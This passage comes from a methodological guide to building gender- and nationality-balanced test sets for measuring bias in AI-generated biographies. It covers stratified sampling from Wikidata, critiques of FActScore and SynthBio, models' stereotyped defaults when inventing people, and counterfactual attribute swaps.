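A set of 450 women, 450 men and 100 non-binary people is a better compromise for most tests. The margin of error for non-binary people falls to about 4 points, so the tester can report their score separately. Weighting each group by its population share gives the overall score an effective sample size of 917.

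Based on Wikidata's figure, English Wikipedia has roughly 1,800 biographies of people whose recorded gender is neither man nor woman. That is probably enough to find 100 non-binary people, but not to fill a cell for every region and occupation. Combining regions for this group is safer than filling cells by guessing. It is also safer to include only people who have publicly described themselves as non-binary.

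### An allocation for two genders and four regions

Suppose a builder can collect 800 biographies and wants results for women and men in four regions, which makes eight cells. The table gives the number of women in each region under three rules, and each region has the same number of men. The population shares are approximate, and the margins of error are again based on a standard deviation of 20 points in every cell.

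| | World population | Proportional | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19% | 76 | 94 | 100 |
| Asia and Oceania | 59% | 236 | 165 | 100 |
| Americas | 13% | 52 | 77 | 100 |
| Europe | 9% | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Effective size for the world average | | 800 | 704 | 489 |
| Margin of error, world average | | ±1.4 | ±1.5 | ±1.8 |
| Margin of error, gap between women and men in Europe | | ±9.2 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 |

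Equal cells are the best choice for most tests. Compared with the proportional sample, they widen the margin of error on the world average by only 0.4 points but narrow the margin on the European gap by almost 4. The margin on the gap in Asia and Oceania grows from ±3.6 to ±5.5, but every region then has the same margin. If the builder cares mainly about the world average, the square-root rule is a good alternative.

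To estimate the world average from equal-sized cells, the tester gives each person from Asia and Oceania a weight of 0.295 ÷ 0.125 = 2.36 and each European a weight of 0.36. The tester can reweight the same scores to match the gender mix of English Wikipedia, using weights of about 0.41 for women and 1.59 for men, which gives an effective sample size of 592. Matching Wikipedia's regions as well would require a reliable count of its biographies by nationality.

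The builder still has to divide each region's share of the dataset among its countries. If the split follows population, about 60 of the 200 people from Asia and Oceania would come from India and almost as many from China. A builder who wants more countries represented can apply the square-root rule within the region.

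## Sampling real people to a chosen distribution

To get real people in chosen proportions, a builder can sort a large pool into cells and draw at random from each one, a method statisticians call stratified sampling. For a biography test it takes five steps:

1. Choose a pool, usually everyone in Wikidata who has a Wikipedia article.
2. Attach a gender, a citizenship and a measure of fame to each person.
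3. Sort the people into cells, such as African women of medium fame.
4. Draw the same number at random from each cell, or as many as the target distribution requires.
5. Check that each person drawn has a source good enough to grade a biography against, and replace anyone who fails with someone from the same cell.

The 800-person set in the previous section has eight cells, one for each combination of two genders and four regions. Adding three levels of fame makes 24 cells of about 33 people each. Women and men in every region then have the same mix of fame levels, so fame can explain much less of any gap between them.

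### Attaching the labels

Citizenship is the label most often missing. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found a gender for 80% of 6.5 million people but a citizenship for only 38%. The gaps were not random, so dropping everyone without a citizenship would change the mix of people. A better approach is to take the missing nationality from the opening of the person's Wikipedia article and check a sample by hand.

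Some people also have more than one citizenship. Kronk counted 5.2 million citizenship statements for 2.5 million people, an average of about two each. An audit can split a person between countries, but a sampler has to put each person in one cell. The nationality stated in the article's first sentence is a reasonable tiebreaker when the two countries are in different regions.

Page views are the easiest measure of fame to get. A single month can catch someone during a scandal, so a longer period is safer. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) averaged monthly views over three years and set the boundaries between its three levels of fame at 1,000 and 100,000 views a month.

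In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), English and Chinese page views correlated at about 0.6 for rivers and car models but only 0.16 for disasters. For a sample of people from many countries, adding up views from all language editions should therefore be fairer than using English views alone.

Some researchers combine several measures of fame. *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses page views, links, article length and the number of outside databases that list the person, among others. *ShadowBench* (2026) uses page views, references and length. Including length is risky when comparing women and men, because Field and colleagues found that women's articles were shorter than those of similar men. Some women would fall into a lower fame level than men whom just as many people read about, so the women in each level would be better known than the men.

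The best measure for a name-only test would be how often the person appears in the model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these counts for OLMo, whose training data is public, but most developers do not publish theirs.

The builder must also decide whether to use the same fame levels for every country. Cekinmez and colleagues set them separately for each one. They gave each country a number *k* based on its population share and took its 5*k* most viewed people as the top level. This rule yields their total of about 1,650 people only if the share is in percent, which makes *k* 88 for India and 1 for Andorra. India's top level is then its 440 most viewed people, and Andorra's is its top five.

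Popularity levels set separately for each country are useful for testing whether a model knows locally important people. But the fifth most viewed Andorran may have fewer readers than an Indian in the middle level, so a difference in the model's results between the two countries could come from fame rather than nationality. To compare countries, a builder should use the same page-view boundaries for all of them.

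### Drawing and checking

The builder should record how many eligible people each cell had before the draw. Suppose there are 60,000 little-known European men and 600 well-known African women, and the builder draws 33 from each cell. Each sampled man represents about 1,800 people, and each sampled woman represents about 18. A tester can use these numbers to weight the scores to match the whole pool.

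Sampling to a chosen distribution works only if the draw is random. Cekinmez and colleagues grouped similar people by computer and chose the person nearest the middle of each group, except at the lowest fame level, where they chose the most viewed. The resulting set is varied, but each person's chance of being chosen is unknown, and the "little-known" people are the best known in their groups because they were selected by page views.

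Many sampled people lack a usable source. *HalluVerse25* (2025) started with 500 people from Wikidata, looked for their Wikipedia articles in three languages, and ended up with usable text for 324 people in English, 260 in Turkish and 214 in Arabic. At those rates, a builder who needs 100 people in a cell would have to draw about 154 for English and 234 for Arabic. The losses probably differ between cells too, so the builder should report them for each one.

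Strict article requirements can undo the balance. *ShadowBench* requires an infobox and at least 15 sentences. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers women from France, China and Azerbaijan whose English articles averaged only 17 sentences. A 15-sentence minimum would probably exclude many of these women, although their articles in the local language were much longer.

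Models can also confuse people who share a name. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one of the models that Min and colleagues tested wrote about the actor William Estes. Removing everyone with a common name would remove more people from some countries, particularly in East Asia, than from others. Adding an occupation and a year of birth to the prompt is better, as long as the grader doesn't count those facts in the model's favour.

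### The FActScore sample

Min and colleagues used this method in 2023 for FActScore. They sorted people in Wikidata who had a Wikipedia page into 20 cells, one for each combination of five levels of fame and four regions. They then drew 183 people, with each cell equally likely, or about nine per cell.

Their measure of fame was the larger of two numbers, how often Wikipedia mentions the person and how often people view the person's page. Either can be too low by mistake. A program that counts mentions may fail to recognise a name, and a page-view count may be filed under a different title. Taking the larger number protects against both errors. "Very rare" people scored below 100 and "very frequent" ones 100,000 or more. (The published boundaries leave out one of the five levels, but each level presumably covers a tenfold range.)

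Human checkers found these results:

| System | Web search | People it answered about | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | No | 85.8% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | Yes | 90.7% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous. PerplexityAI's precision also fell by half, even though it uses search. With a drop as steep as ChatGPT's, moving 10% of a group from the top level of fame to the bottom would lower the group's average by 6.4 points. That is larger than many of the gaps between groups that testers want to measure, so fame needs to be one of the variables that define the sampling cells.

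Part of the drop may come from gaps in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare people and found support for three, including the claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. If a tenth of all the rejected claims about the rarest people were true, ChatGPT's precision on them would be about 24% instead of 16%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%, but even 27% would leave most of the drop unexplained.

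These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, OpenAI used FActScore's prompts to test newer models and had its o3 model check the claims on the web:

| Model | Wrong claims, no browsing | Wrong claims, with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 3.7% | 1.0% |

OpenAI's results without browsing are more comparable to ChatGPT's 58.3%, but the checker and source have changed, so the difference between the scores is not a reliable measure of improvement. In the separate results with browsing, GPT-5 makes too few errors for the test to reveal large differences between groups. Even if all of its errors were about people from one of the four regions, its error rate there would be only about 4%. To find gaps in current models, a dataset builder will need more obscure people than FActScore has, or a measure of what the biographies leave out.

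#### Gaps in the design

FActScore does not divide its cells by gender. If women were a fifth of the people in each cell, the list would contain about 37 women, or fewer than two per cell, and two or three of the 20 cells would probably have none. There would be too few women to compare with men within a region.

The regions are also very broad. Latin America and Africa form a single region with about 46 people. If three-quarters of them were Latin American, only 11 or 12 would be African, and a model that scored 20 points lower on Africans would score only 5 points lower on the whole region. Europe is combined with the Middle East. North America is its own region and makes up a quarter of the sample, although the United States and Canada have about 5% of the world's people.

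FActScore is much better designed than a random sample of Wikipedia, and its main weakness is easy to fix. Using three fame levels instead of five, separating Africa from Latin America and adding gender would give 30 cells. With ten people in each, the set would have 300 people, including 150 women instead of about 37.

### When cells run short

English Wikipedia has about 435,000 biographies of women. If 5% of these were about Africans, there would be almost 22,000 African women to choose from, which is plenty for a few broad cells. But dividing them by 54 countries, ten occupations and three levels of fame would leave an average of about 13 women per cell, and many cells would be empty.

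Song and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for women who had both an English article and one in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. They had 1,500 candidates each for France and China but only 434 for Azerbaijan. They also wanted roughly equal numbers of artists, athletes, politicians and scientists. When one of these groups ran out, they filled the remaining places from the rest of the pool, which kept the total at 100 but left the occupations unbalanced. Of the 100 women they chose from China, 35 were athletes and 3 were scientists.

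An even gender split is nearly impossible in some occupations. Kronk found that women were 0.6% of the baseball players in Wikidata and 11.2% of the physicists, but almost exactly half of the opera singers and dancers. A dataset builder who wants every occupation to be half women will therefore have to include nearly every woman, however obscure, in some occupations, while choosing the men from thousands.

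When a category has too few people, a dataset builder can broaden the categories or accept sources in other languages. In Song and colleagues' set, local-language articles contained 89 claims on average, compared with 31 in the English ones. The researchers deliberately favoured women with longer local articles, so this difference isn't typical. But a grader who used only English Wikipedia would mark many true statements about these women as unsupported.

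### Why people with articles are a special group

Even a balanced sample of Wikipedia biographies leaves out everyone without an article, probably including many of the women whose biographies a model would write worst.

Hand-made lists, such as those Fan and Gardent used, are a quick way to find women. But a list with a title like "Famous Women you should know" favours famous people, and weighting cannot turn it into a random sample.

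Models were probably also trained on the articles that graders use to check their output. If the prompt gives only a name, a model that has memorised that person's article can get full marks by repeating it. Memorisation helps most with famous people, because other websites copy and quote their articles. This matters more when the test is meant to measure how well a model can research and write about someone new than when it only checks whether the biography is true.

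Publishing a list of names also carries the risk that developers will train on it. FActScore's names have been public since 2023, and researchers still use them, for example in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026). That study also tells the model to leave out anything it is unsure of and says that brief biographies are fine, so its scores are not comparable with FActScore's original ones. A dataset builder can avoid the training risk by publishing the sampling program and drawing new people for each round of tests.

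### Wider pools

Nekoei and Sinn (2021) assembled a pool of over seven million people in *Human Biographical Record (HBR)*. They started from Wikidata and filled gaps with programs that read Wikipedia in 292 languages. The record also includes page views and the number of languages in which each person has an article, so a dataset builder can group people by fame without collecting more data.

| Pool | People | Gender known | Country known | Who counted |
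|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, 2026 | 6,505,428 | 80.3% | 38.3% | Kronk |
| Human Biographical Record, 2020 | 7,015,353 | 83.8% | 77.6% | Nekoei and Sinn |
| The same, only people with a Wikipedia page | 3,645,704 | 99.7% | 99.6% | Nekoei and Sinn |

The country figures measure different things. Kronk counted citizenships, while Nekoei and Sinn assigned each person to the country where that person was mostly active. Under their method, Leonardo da Vinci, who was born in Italy and died in France, counts as Italian.

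Nearly half of the people in the Human Biographical Record have no Wikipedia page. Judging from the table, their gender is known in about 67% of cases and their country in about 54%. A Wikipedia sample misses these people, but they are also the hardest to classify by gender and country and to find a source for. Nekoei and Sinn checked their labels against human readers for 310 people and found the gender right every time and the main country right 96% of the time. However, all 310 had a Wikipedia page, so the check is little evidence of the labels' accuracy for people without one.

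The record's data are also from 2020, and it treats any gender other than male or female as missing, so a dataset builder would have to find non-binary people elsewhere. For most tests, the useful entries are the 3.6 million people with a page in some language, still far more than the 2.1 million with a biography in English.

Sampling from a complete register of an office or profession avoids Wikipedia's selection of subjects altogether. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) uses 200 politicians from WhoGov, a database of more than 58,000 cabinet members around the world, and another 200 from US legislators. A minister is in WhoGov whether or not they have a Wikipedia article. Models are scored only on facts missing from Wikipedia, so they cannot succeed by reciting the article.

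With this approach, models that searched the web usually did worse on politicians from outside the United States. They scored lower on non-Americans in six of the seven main comparisons, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Grok 4 Fast started with the Wikipedia text, its F-score was 0.77 on Americans and 0.71 on the others. But the Americans were legislators and the others were ministers, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in office.

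The answer key is also a weakness, because Zhu built it from facts that the models had found and a judge model had confirmed. If every model missed a minister's early career because the records were in a local archive, that career is not in the key and no model loses points for omitting it. The true gap could therefore be larger.

Registers are the best choice when a tester cares about one profession and has the resources for the extra research. They are less practical for a general test because few professions have a worldwide register and each new source needs its own checks.

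### How recent tests choose their people

Few recent biography tests use samples balanced by gender or nationality. Some include only famous people. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) starts with the 1,929 people on a Wikipedia list of vital articles and keeps 1,640 after checking the data. Most models will do well on such a set, and the results cannot show how well they write about less famous people.

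Others choose a single profession. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses biographies of 524 computer scientists from a 2023 list. If the list has the same share of women as computer scientists in Wikidata (14.8%), it includes about 78 women. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. As with BOLD's actors, results for these philosophers may not apply to anyone else. Their nationality is also harder to grade, because a model that calls a Prussian "German" could lose a point for a reasonable answer.

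Dataset builders control fame more often than any other attribute. *ShadowBench* compares the top and bottom tenth of actors and tennis players, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* samples the Chinese part of its dataset evenly from three levels of page views. Cekinmez and colleagues control both fame and country, but not gender. Song and colleagues choose people by gender and country, but include only women, so their dataset cannot be used to compare women with men.

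None of these tests samples a set number of women and men from each region and level of fame. The data and methods to do so have existed for years, and the extra work is mostly labelling nationality and checking sources.

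## Building a test set of fictional people

A test set of fictional people can include as many people in each group as the target distribution requires, even in groups where real biographies may run out, such as Kenyan theologians or non-binary mountaineers. The invented people also won't appear in a system's training data unless the test set has leaked. However, the builder has to make up every fact, and the method suits only tests that supply an infobox, because an invented person's name alone doesn't determine a correct biography.

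SynthBio is the best-known test set of fictional people, and Yuan and colleagues published enough detail to show where it departed from the balance they planned.

### The steps behind SynthBio

1. Yuan and colleagues chose eight occupations. Musicians, sportspeople, scientists, writers and artists have some of the ten most common infobox types on Wikipedia, while mountaineers, spies and theologians have some of the 20 least common. The plan was 350 people for each occupation, or 2,800 in all.
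2. A program gave each person a gender (male, female or non-binary, with equal probability), a nationality from a list of five that it had picked at random for that occupation, and a birth date between 1850 and 2000.
3. A language model made up the remaining facts. It suggested a name first, then the places of birth and death, then everything else two or three facts at a time, with its earlier answers in view.
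4. Human editors corrected the infoboxes. They looked for impossible facts, such as a death in 2054 or a saxophonist who lived before the invention of the saxophone.
5. A second model of the same size wrote three biographies from each corrected infobox.
6. Human editors deleted anything that the infobox did not support, added facts that the model had left out, and discarded biographies that were too hard to fix.

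The researchers left out politicians, although "officeholder" is the most common infobox type. Its fields differ from office to office, and an invented president is hard to fit into real history.

| | Infoboxes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 2,793 | 8,304 |
| Discarded | 64 (2%) | 3,612 (43%) |
| Edited | 1,216 (44%) | 4,555 (55%) |
| Average time per review | 154 seconds | 239 seconds |

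The final set has 2,249 infoboxes and 4,692 biographies, of which only 137 needed no editing. Reviewing took about 670 hours, or roughly nine minutes for each biography kept. The models date from 2021, and current ones would probably write far fewer unusable drafts, so the same set should take less work today.

About 480 infoboxes were lost between the first review and the final set, presumably because editors had rejected all three of their biographies. If the rejections had been random, only about 225 would have been lost. Some kinds of people were therefore probably harder to write about than others and ended up with a smaller share of the final set than planned.

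### How the gender balance slipped

Yuan and colleagues intended each gender to make up a third of the set. These are the percentages of biographies by majority pronoun:

| | he | she | they | no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Drafts | 45 | 40 | 9 | 6 |
| Final set | 38 | 37 | 23 | 2 |

In the drafts, the model had evidently used "he" or "she" for most non-binary people. Editors corrected many of these pronouns, but the share of "they" was still ten percentage points below the target afterward.

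The gender labels in the infoboxes hardly changed. *Born Differently Makes a Difference* (Fang, Dinesh and colleagues, 2024) swapped attributes in SynthBio's infoboxes, and the averages it reports imply that about a third of the people in the final set still have the label "non-binary". So either many of the biographies of people with that label use the wrong pronouns, or editors discarded more of those biographies than of others.

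Yuan and colleagues found that inconsistent pronouns remained after editing and were especially common for non-binary people. One sentence about Susanne Strasser uses "they" and then "her". The biography of Alvaro Ochoa, a non-binary playwright, switches from "he" to "they" between sentences. These errors make the scores for non-binary people less reliable, because a system that correctly writes "they" throughout will not match such a reference text.

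A program could have found most of these errors by comparing the pronouns in each biography with the gender in its infobox. Such a check is best run after the last round of editing. Counting only the labels would have shown an almost perfect balance.

### The 40 nationalities

Fang and colleagues list SynthBio's nationalities and sort them into six regions:

| Region | Number | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|
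| Europe | 16 | Albanian, Andorran, Austrian, British, Czech, French, Georgian, German, Greenlandic, Latvian, Lithuanian, Russian, Slovakian, Swedish, Swiss, Turkish |
| Asia–Pacific | 10 | Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakhstani, Kyrgyzstani, Laotian, Samoan, South Korean, Sri Lankan |
| Africa | 6 | Algerian, Congolese, Gabonese, Kenyan, South African, Zimbabwean |
| South and Latin America | 5 | Brazilian, Costa Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan, Venezuelan |
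| Middle East | 2 | Jordanian, Qatari |
| North America | 1 | American |

Nobody in SynthBio is Indian or Nigerian, although India and Nigeria together have about a fifth of the world's people. Europe has 40% of the dataset's nationalities but about 9% of the world's population. Some of this overrepresentation depends on how countries are classified, since moving Turkey and Georgia to Asia and Greenland to North America would leave Europe with 13 nationalities. The rest comes from drawing countries at random, which favours regions with many small states. The plan was to include about 70 people of each nationality, so Andorra would have about as many as China.

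Yuan and colleagues write that their fictional people come from a wider variety of countries than the people in WikiBio. The fictional people are certainly spread more evenly across countries, but WikiBio has more than 700,000 real people and almost certainly covers many more than 40 countries.

The more serious problem is that nationality is tied to occupation. SynthBio has exactly five nationalities for each of its eight occupations, so apparently no nationality was used for more than one occupation. The athletes in the published examples are Chinese, Qatari, Brazilian, Kyrgyzstani and Georgian, which would be all five, and a published Jordanian is a theologian. A gap between Qataris and Jordanians could therefore be a gap between athletes and theologians, and weighting cannot correct for this if the dataset has no Qatari theologians or Jordanian athletes.

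With 2,800 people, the test set could have balanced nationality and occupation. Crossing 40 nationalities with eight occupations gives 320 combinations, so an even split would put almost nine people in each.

### Facts that do not fit the person

Only about one in 40 people in the plan is American, but American and European institutions appear throughout the set. Seung Ki Ahn is Korean and served in the US military. Beata Gogia has Georgian nationality, citizenship and hometown, yet competed for the United States at the Olympics, perhaps because the model confused the country with the US state. The infobox of the Andorran philosopher Mari Rami gives the birthplace as "Andorra, United States". Yuan and colleagues report that birthplaces unrelated to a person's nationality are more common in SynthBio than in WikiBio.

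The invented lives are also alike. Yuan and colleagues print entries for four writers, from Turkey, Andorra, Costa Rica and Germany. All four have a PhD, and three died of a heart attack. In the whole set, 5.1% of people have a PhD listed under education, compared with 2% of the US population. The true excess is probably larger, because only musicians, athletes and writers have an education field. If all the PhDs are in those three groups, about 14% of their members have one.

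Some of the supposedly invented facts are real. The Turkish writer, Tacettin Güntekin, is credited with *Saatleri Ayarlama Enstitüsü* and *Çalıkuşu*, which are real novels by Ahmet Hamdi Tanpınar and Reşat Nuri Güntekin, respectively. A system that has learned who wrote them may contradict the infobox, and the test will count that as an error. Other model-written people closely match real ones. An example in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) is Robert Chomsky, a linguist born on December 7, 1928, who developed generative grammar. Apart from the first name, all of this is true of Noam Chomsky. Searching the web for each name and each named work would catch most such cases.

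These flaws matter most for comparisons by nationality. SynthBio's labels are much better balanced than its content. For example, the biography of a Costa Rican who studied at the University of California, San Diego, tests whether a system can write "Costa Rican", but hardly tests whether it can handle the country's universities, prizes or place names.

The editors were skilled English speakers in Hyderabad, India, and few could have known the military or the universities of all 40 countries. An editor from the country concerned, or one with a list of its institutions, would be more likely to notice such mistakes.

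### Why systems scored lower on SynthBio

Yuan and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model T5 on WikiBio and tested them on both sets. The scores were much lower on SynthBio. An obvious explanation is that the balanced set exposed a weakness on women, non-Western people and rare occupations that WikiBio had hidden. The results for the largest model do not support it:

| | WikiBio | SynthBio |
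|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L of T5's text | 41.9 | 20.4 |
| PARENT precision of T5's text | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness of T5's text, from 1 to 4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Infobox facts that T5's text mentions | 35% | 33% |
| Faithfulness of the reference text, from 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Infobox facts that the reference text mentions | 44% | 86% |

The first two rows are automatic scores, and the others come from human raters who compared samples with the infoboxes. A text is faithful if it contains only information from the infobox.

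T5 did equally well on all genders in SynthBio, so gender balance explains none of the 21-point drop. Yuan and colleagues do not report the average scores for each gender, but with roughly 750 people of each gender and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a gap would be about 2 points, so a gap large enough to matter would have shown up.

Results varied more by nationality. PARENT F-scores were low throughout, ranging from 0.028 to 0.084, and Yuan and colleagues found no pattern to which nationalities scored higher. Each nationality has only about 56 people in the final set and apparently a single occupation, so chance and occupation could explain much of the variation. Rare occupations were no harder than common ones.

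Human raters also found T5's text more faithful on SynthBio than on WikiBio, the reverse of the automatic result. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores on WikiBio are too high because its reference texts are noisy. They cite earlier work on machine translation, where poor reference texts also inflated automatic scores.

The number of facts in each text suggests how this happens. Infoboxes average about 12 facts in WikiBio and 20 in SynthBio. On WikiBio, T5 mentions four or five facts and the reference text five or six. On SynthBio, T5 mentions six or seven and the reference text about 17. T5 had learned from Wikipedia to write openings that leave out most of the infobox. This matters little on WikiBio, where the reference texts do the same, but a great deal on SynthBio, where editors had added the missing facts. SynthBio therefore did reveal a real weakness in T5, which omits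 two-thirds of the facts it is given. But it did so because its reference texts were more complete, and a set of 2,249 American men with equally complete biographies would probably have revealed the same weakness.

Yuan and colleagues also rule out memory as a cause of the drop, but their argument here is weaker. They say memorised facts would have helped T5 in the human ratings on WikiBio. Suppose T5 has memorised that a real footballer played for Leeds and adds this to the biography, although the infobox does not mention it. The Wikipedia text probably does, so ROUGE goes up. But human raters compare the biography only with the infobox, so faithfulness goes down. Memory would therefore produce the same pattern as noisy references and may explain part of the difference.

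Editing the biographies changed the scores too. T5's ROUGE-L was 17.4 against the unedited drafts and 20.4 against the final texts. By Yuan and colleagues' count, the average biography shrank from 234 words to 112. The shorter texts were probably easier for T5 to match, though Yuan and colleagues attribute the higher score to longer references. A score on a fictional set therefore depends on how its editors write, and comparing it with a score on real people is risky. Comparing systems is safer, since the three sizes of T5 ranked in the same order on both sets.

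T5 is small and old by current standards, and the training data of newer systems may include SynthBio itself, which has been public since 2021. As with real names, the remedy is to use a new set of people for each round of testing.

### Whom models invent when nobody specifies

It might seem simpler to ask a model for a varied set of people and let it choose their genders and nationalities. Recent studies show how badly this can go. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe a person to match each set. Every model received the same answers, but the people they invented had very different genders:

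| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The invented people lived in large American cities, except for some in London. Their gender depended on the other facts in the prompt. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking these models to invent spies or criminals for a test set could produce a harmful stereotype as well as the wrong balance.

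A model can produce a reasonable gender balance overall but not within each occupation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations, with each request in a fresh conversation. In the typical occupation, the most common gender made up 100% of the workers invented by DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium, 99% of those invented by GPT-4, and 89% of those invented by Gemini 2.5. A test set of mostly male electricians and mostly female nurses might have equal numbers of women and men, but gender and occupation would still be confounded.

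The models sometimes reversed gender stereotypes. In 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers were women where most real workers are men, or vice versa. In 20 of those 27, the models overrepresented women. Women are 15% of American engineers but 78% of the engineers Gemini invented. All four models made most of their chefs women, although women are only 23% of real chefs.

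Other tests have produced different results for the same jobs. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), models almost never gave women's names to engineers, plumbers or carpenters, in either English or Persian. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), women were typically 65% to over 80% of the characters that ten models invented for stories about 106 occupations.

Models rarely use feminine pronouns for talking animals in stories. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) collected 23,800 short stories from six models and found masculine pronouns for 40.6% of the animals and feminine ones for 2.2%. Most of the others were "it" or had no pronoun. People who completed almost the same story used feminine pronouns 13.4% of the time. Animal stories are only indirect evidence about biographies, but the study illustrates how much a model's default pronouns can change with the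 kind of text.

The language of the prompt can also affect the gender balance. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models mostly agreed with the survey when asked the same questions, but six of them shifted significantly towards men when asked for a film, podcast or other piece of media about someone doing the task. The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller when the researchers asked about the same countries in English. A builder who checks the balance only in English could therefore miss a skew towards men among people generated in other languages.

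There is less evidence on nationality, but it points towards a strong Western skew. In one collection of generated people from *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), 17.5% are from the United States, 8.7% from Poland, 4.4% from the Netherlands, 3.3% from India and 0.23% from China. The prompts may have contributed to this mix, so the exact shares may not hold for other sets.

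The newest models in these gender tests date from 2025, and current models may have different defaults. The results disagree too much for someone building a new set to predict its balance from any of them.

### Fixing the attributes outside the model

Telling a model to avoid bias does not reliably work. In Kazemi and colleagues' tests, such instructions reduced the shift towards men, but some of the most natural wordings produced too many women instead. Researchers can also train a model to give more varied answers, as in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions*. But a program that draws from a list gets the right shares without training, and it can produce the exact number of people needed for each combination of gender and nationality.

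Recent builders of large sets of invented people use such programs. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which built a bank of 743,010 imaginary chatbot users, drew occupations independently of region after models had made too many Swiss people watchmakers or software engineers and too many people from Eastern Europe and Asia farm workers. About 95% of the profiles then passed a quality check, which flagged 0.2% for serious stereotypes.

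*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas, a collection that also takes demographic attributes from a separate program but keeps the correlations between them. The program uses population statistics, including how education varies with sex and place. This makes the invented population realistic, but it also reproduces real confounding, for example between gender and education. Drawing each attribute independently is better for measuring gaps between groups, even though it produces some historically unlikely people.

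Choosing facts at random doesn't balance a dataset if the lists they are drawn from are unbalanced. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses fictional biographies in which a program draws every fact at random, but all 200 possible birthplaces are American cities. That was harmless in a study of how models memorise facts, but the same list would be unsuitable for a test of nationality balance.

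Even when gender and nationality are fixed, the model can still fill in everything else by stereotype. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) gave four models a person's gender, race or age and had them generate the rest of the profile. Command R+ made 70% of men but only 18% of women politically conservative, and 60% of White people but no Black people. SynthBio's Western universities have a similar cause, since Yuan and colleagues fixed the nationality and let the model generate the university.

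A builder starting today could avoid most of SynthBio's problems with this procedure:

1. Have a program list every combination of gender, nationality and occupation, with the same number of people in each, and draw birth years independently.
2. Draw names, birthplaces, universities and employers from separate lists for each country.
3. Let a model fill in the remaining facts, then count these by gender and nationality to find stereotypes.
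4. Check pronouns, dates and places by program before any human review, and search for real people and works.
5. Replace every discarded person with another from the same cell, and count labels and pronouns again at the end.

The lists in the second step take the most work, so a builder with little time should cover fewer countries properly instead of adding more by name only. Four countries from each of five regions, crossed with two genders and five occupations, make 200 cells, and four people in each cell give a set of 800.

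At SynthBio's rates, editors would need about 35 hours to review 800 infoboxes. Adding one finished biography for each person would bring the total to roughly 130 hours. Measures such as ROUGE require those biographies, but a grader who checks a system's claims against the infobox doesn't need them.

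## Changing only the gender or nationality in the input

Even on a balanced test set, differences in career or birth year can explain a gap in results between women and men. Matching people on these attributes helps, but a dataset builder cannot match them on everything. SynthBio's fictional women and men also differ in more than gender.

To make a counterfactual pair, the tester copies an infobox and changes "male" to "female" or "Kyrgyzstani" to "Swedish", then gives both versions to the system. Everything else is the same, so any consistent difference between the two texts must come from the change.

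The formal version of this idea is counterfactual fairness, which Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses to test summaries of care records. In simplified form, a system is fair to a person if, for every possible output *y*,

*P*(*y* | *a*, *x*) = *P*(*y* | *a*′, *x*)

where *a* is the person's real gender or nationality, *a*′ is the replacement and *x* is everything else in the input. The definition compares probabilities because many systems write a different text each time, so a tester should generate several texts from each version.

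Using pairs also reduces the number of texts needed. Some infoboxes are hard to write about whatever the gender, so the scores of the two versions tend to be correlated. If scores have a standard deviation of *σ* and the two versions correlate at *r*, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2(1 − *r*)). This is 15.5 points if *σ* is 20 points and *r* is 0.7 (an invented value). About 75 pairs, or 150 texts, then give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, compared with about 500 texts when the women and men are different people.

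### Swapping labels in SynthBio

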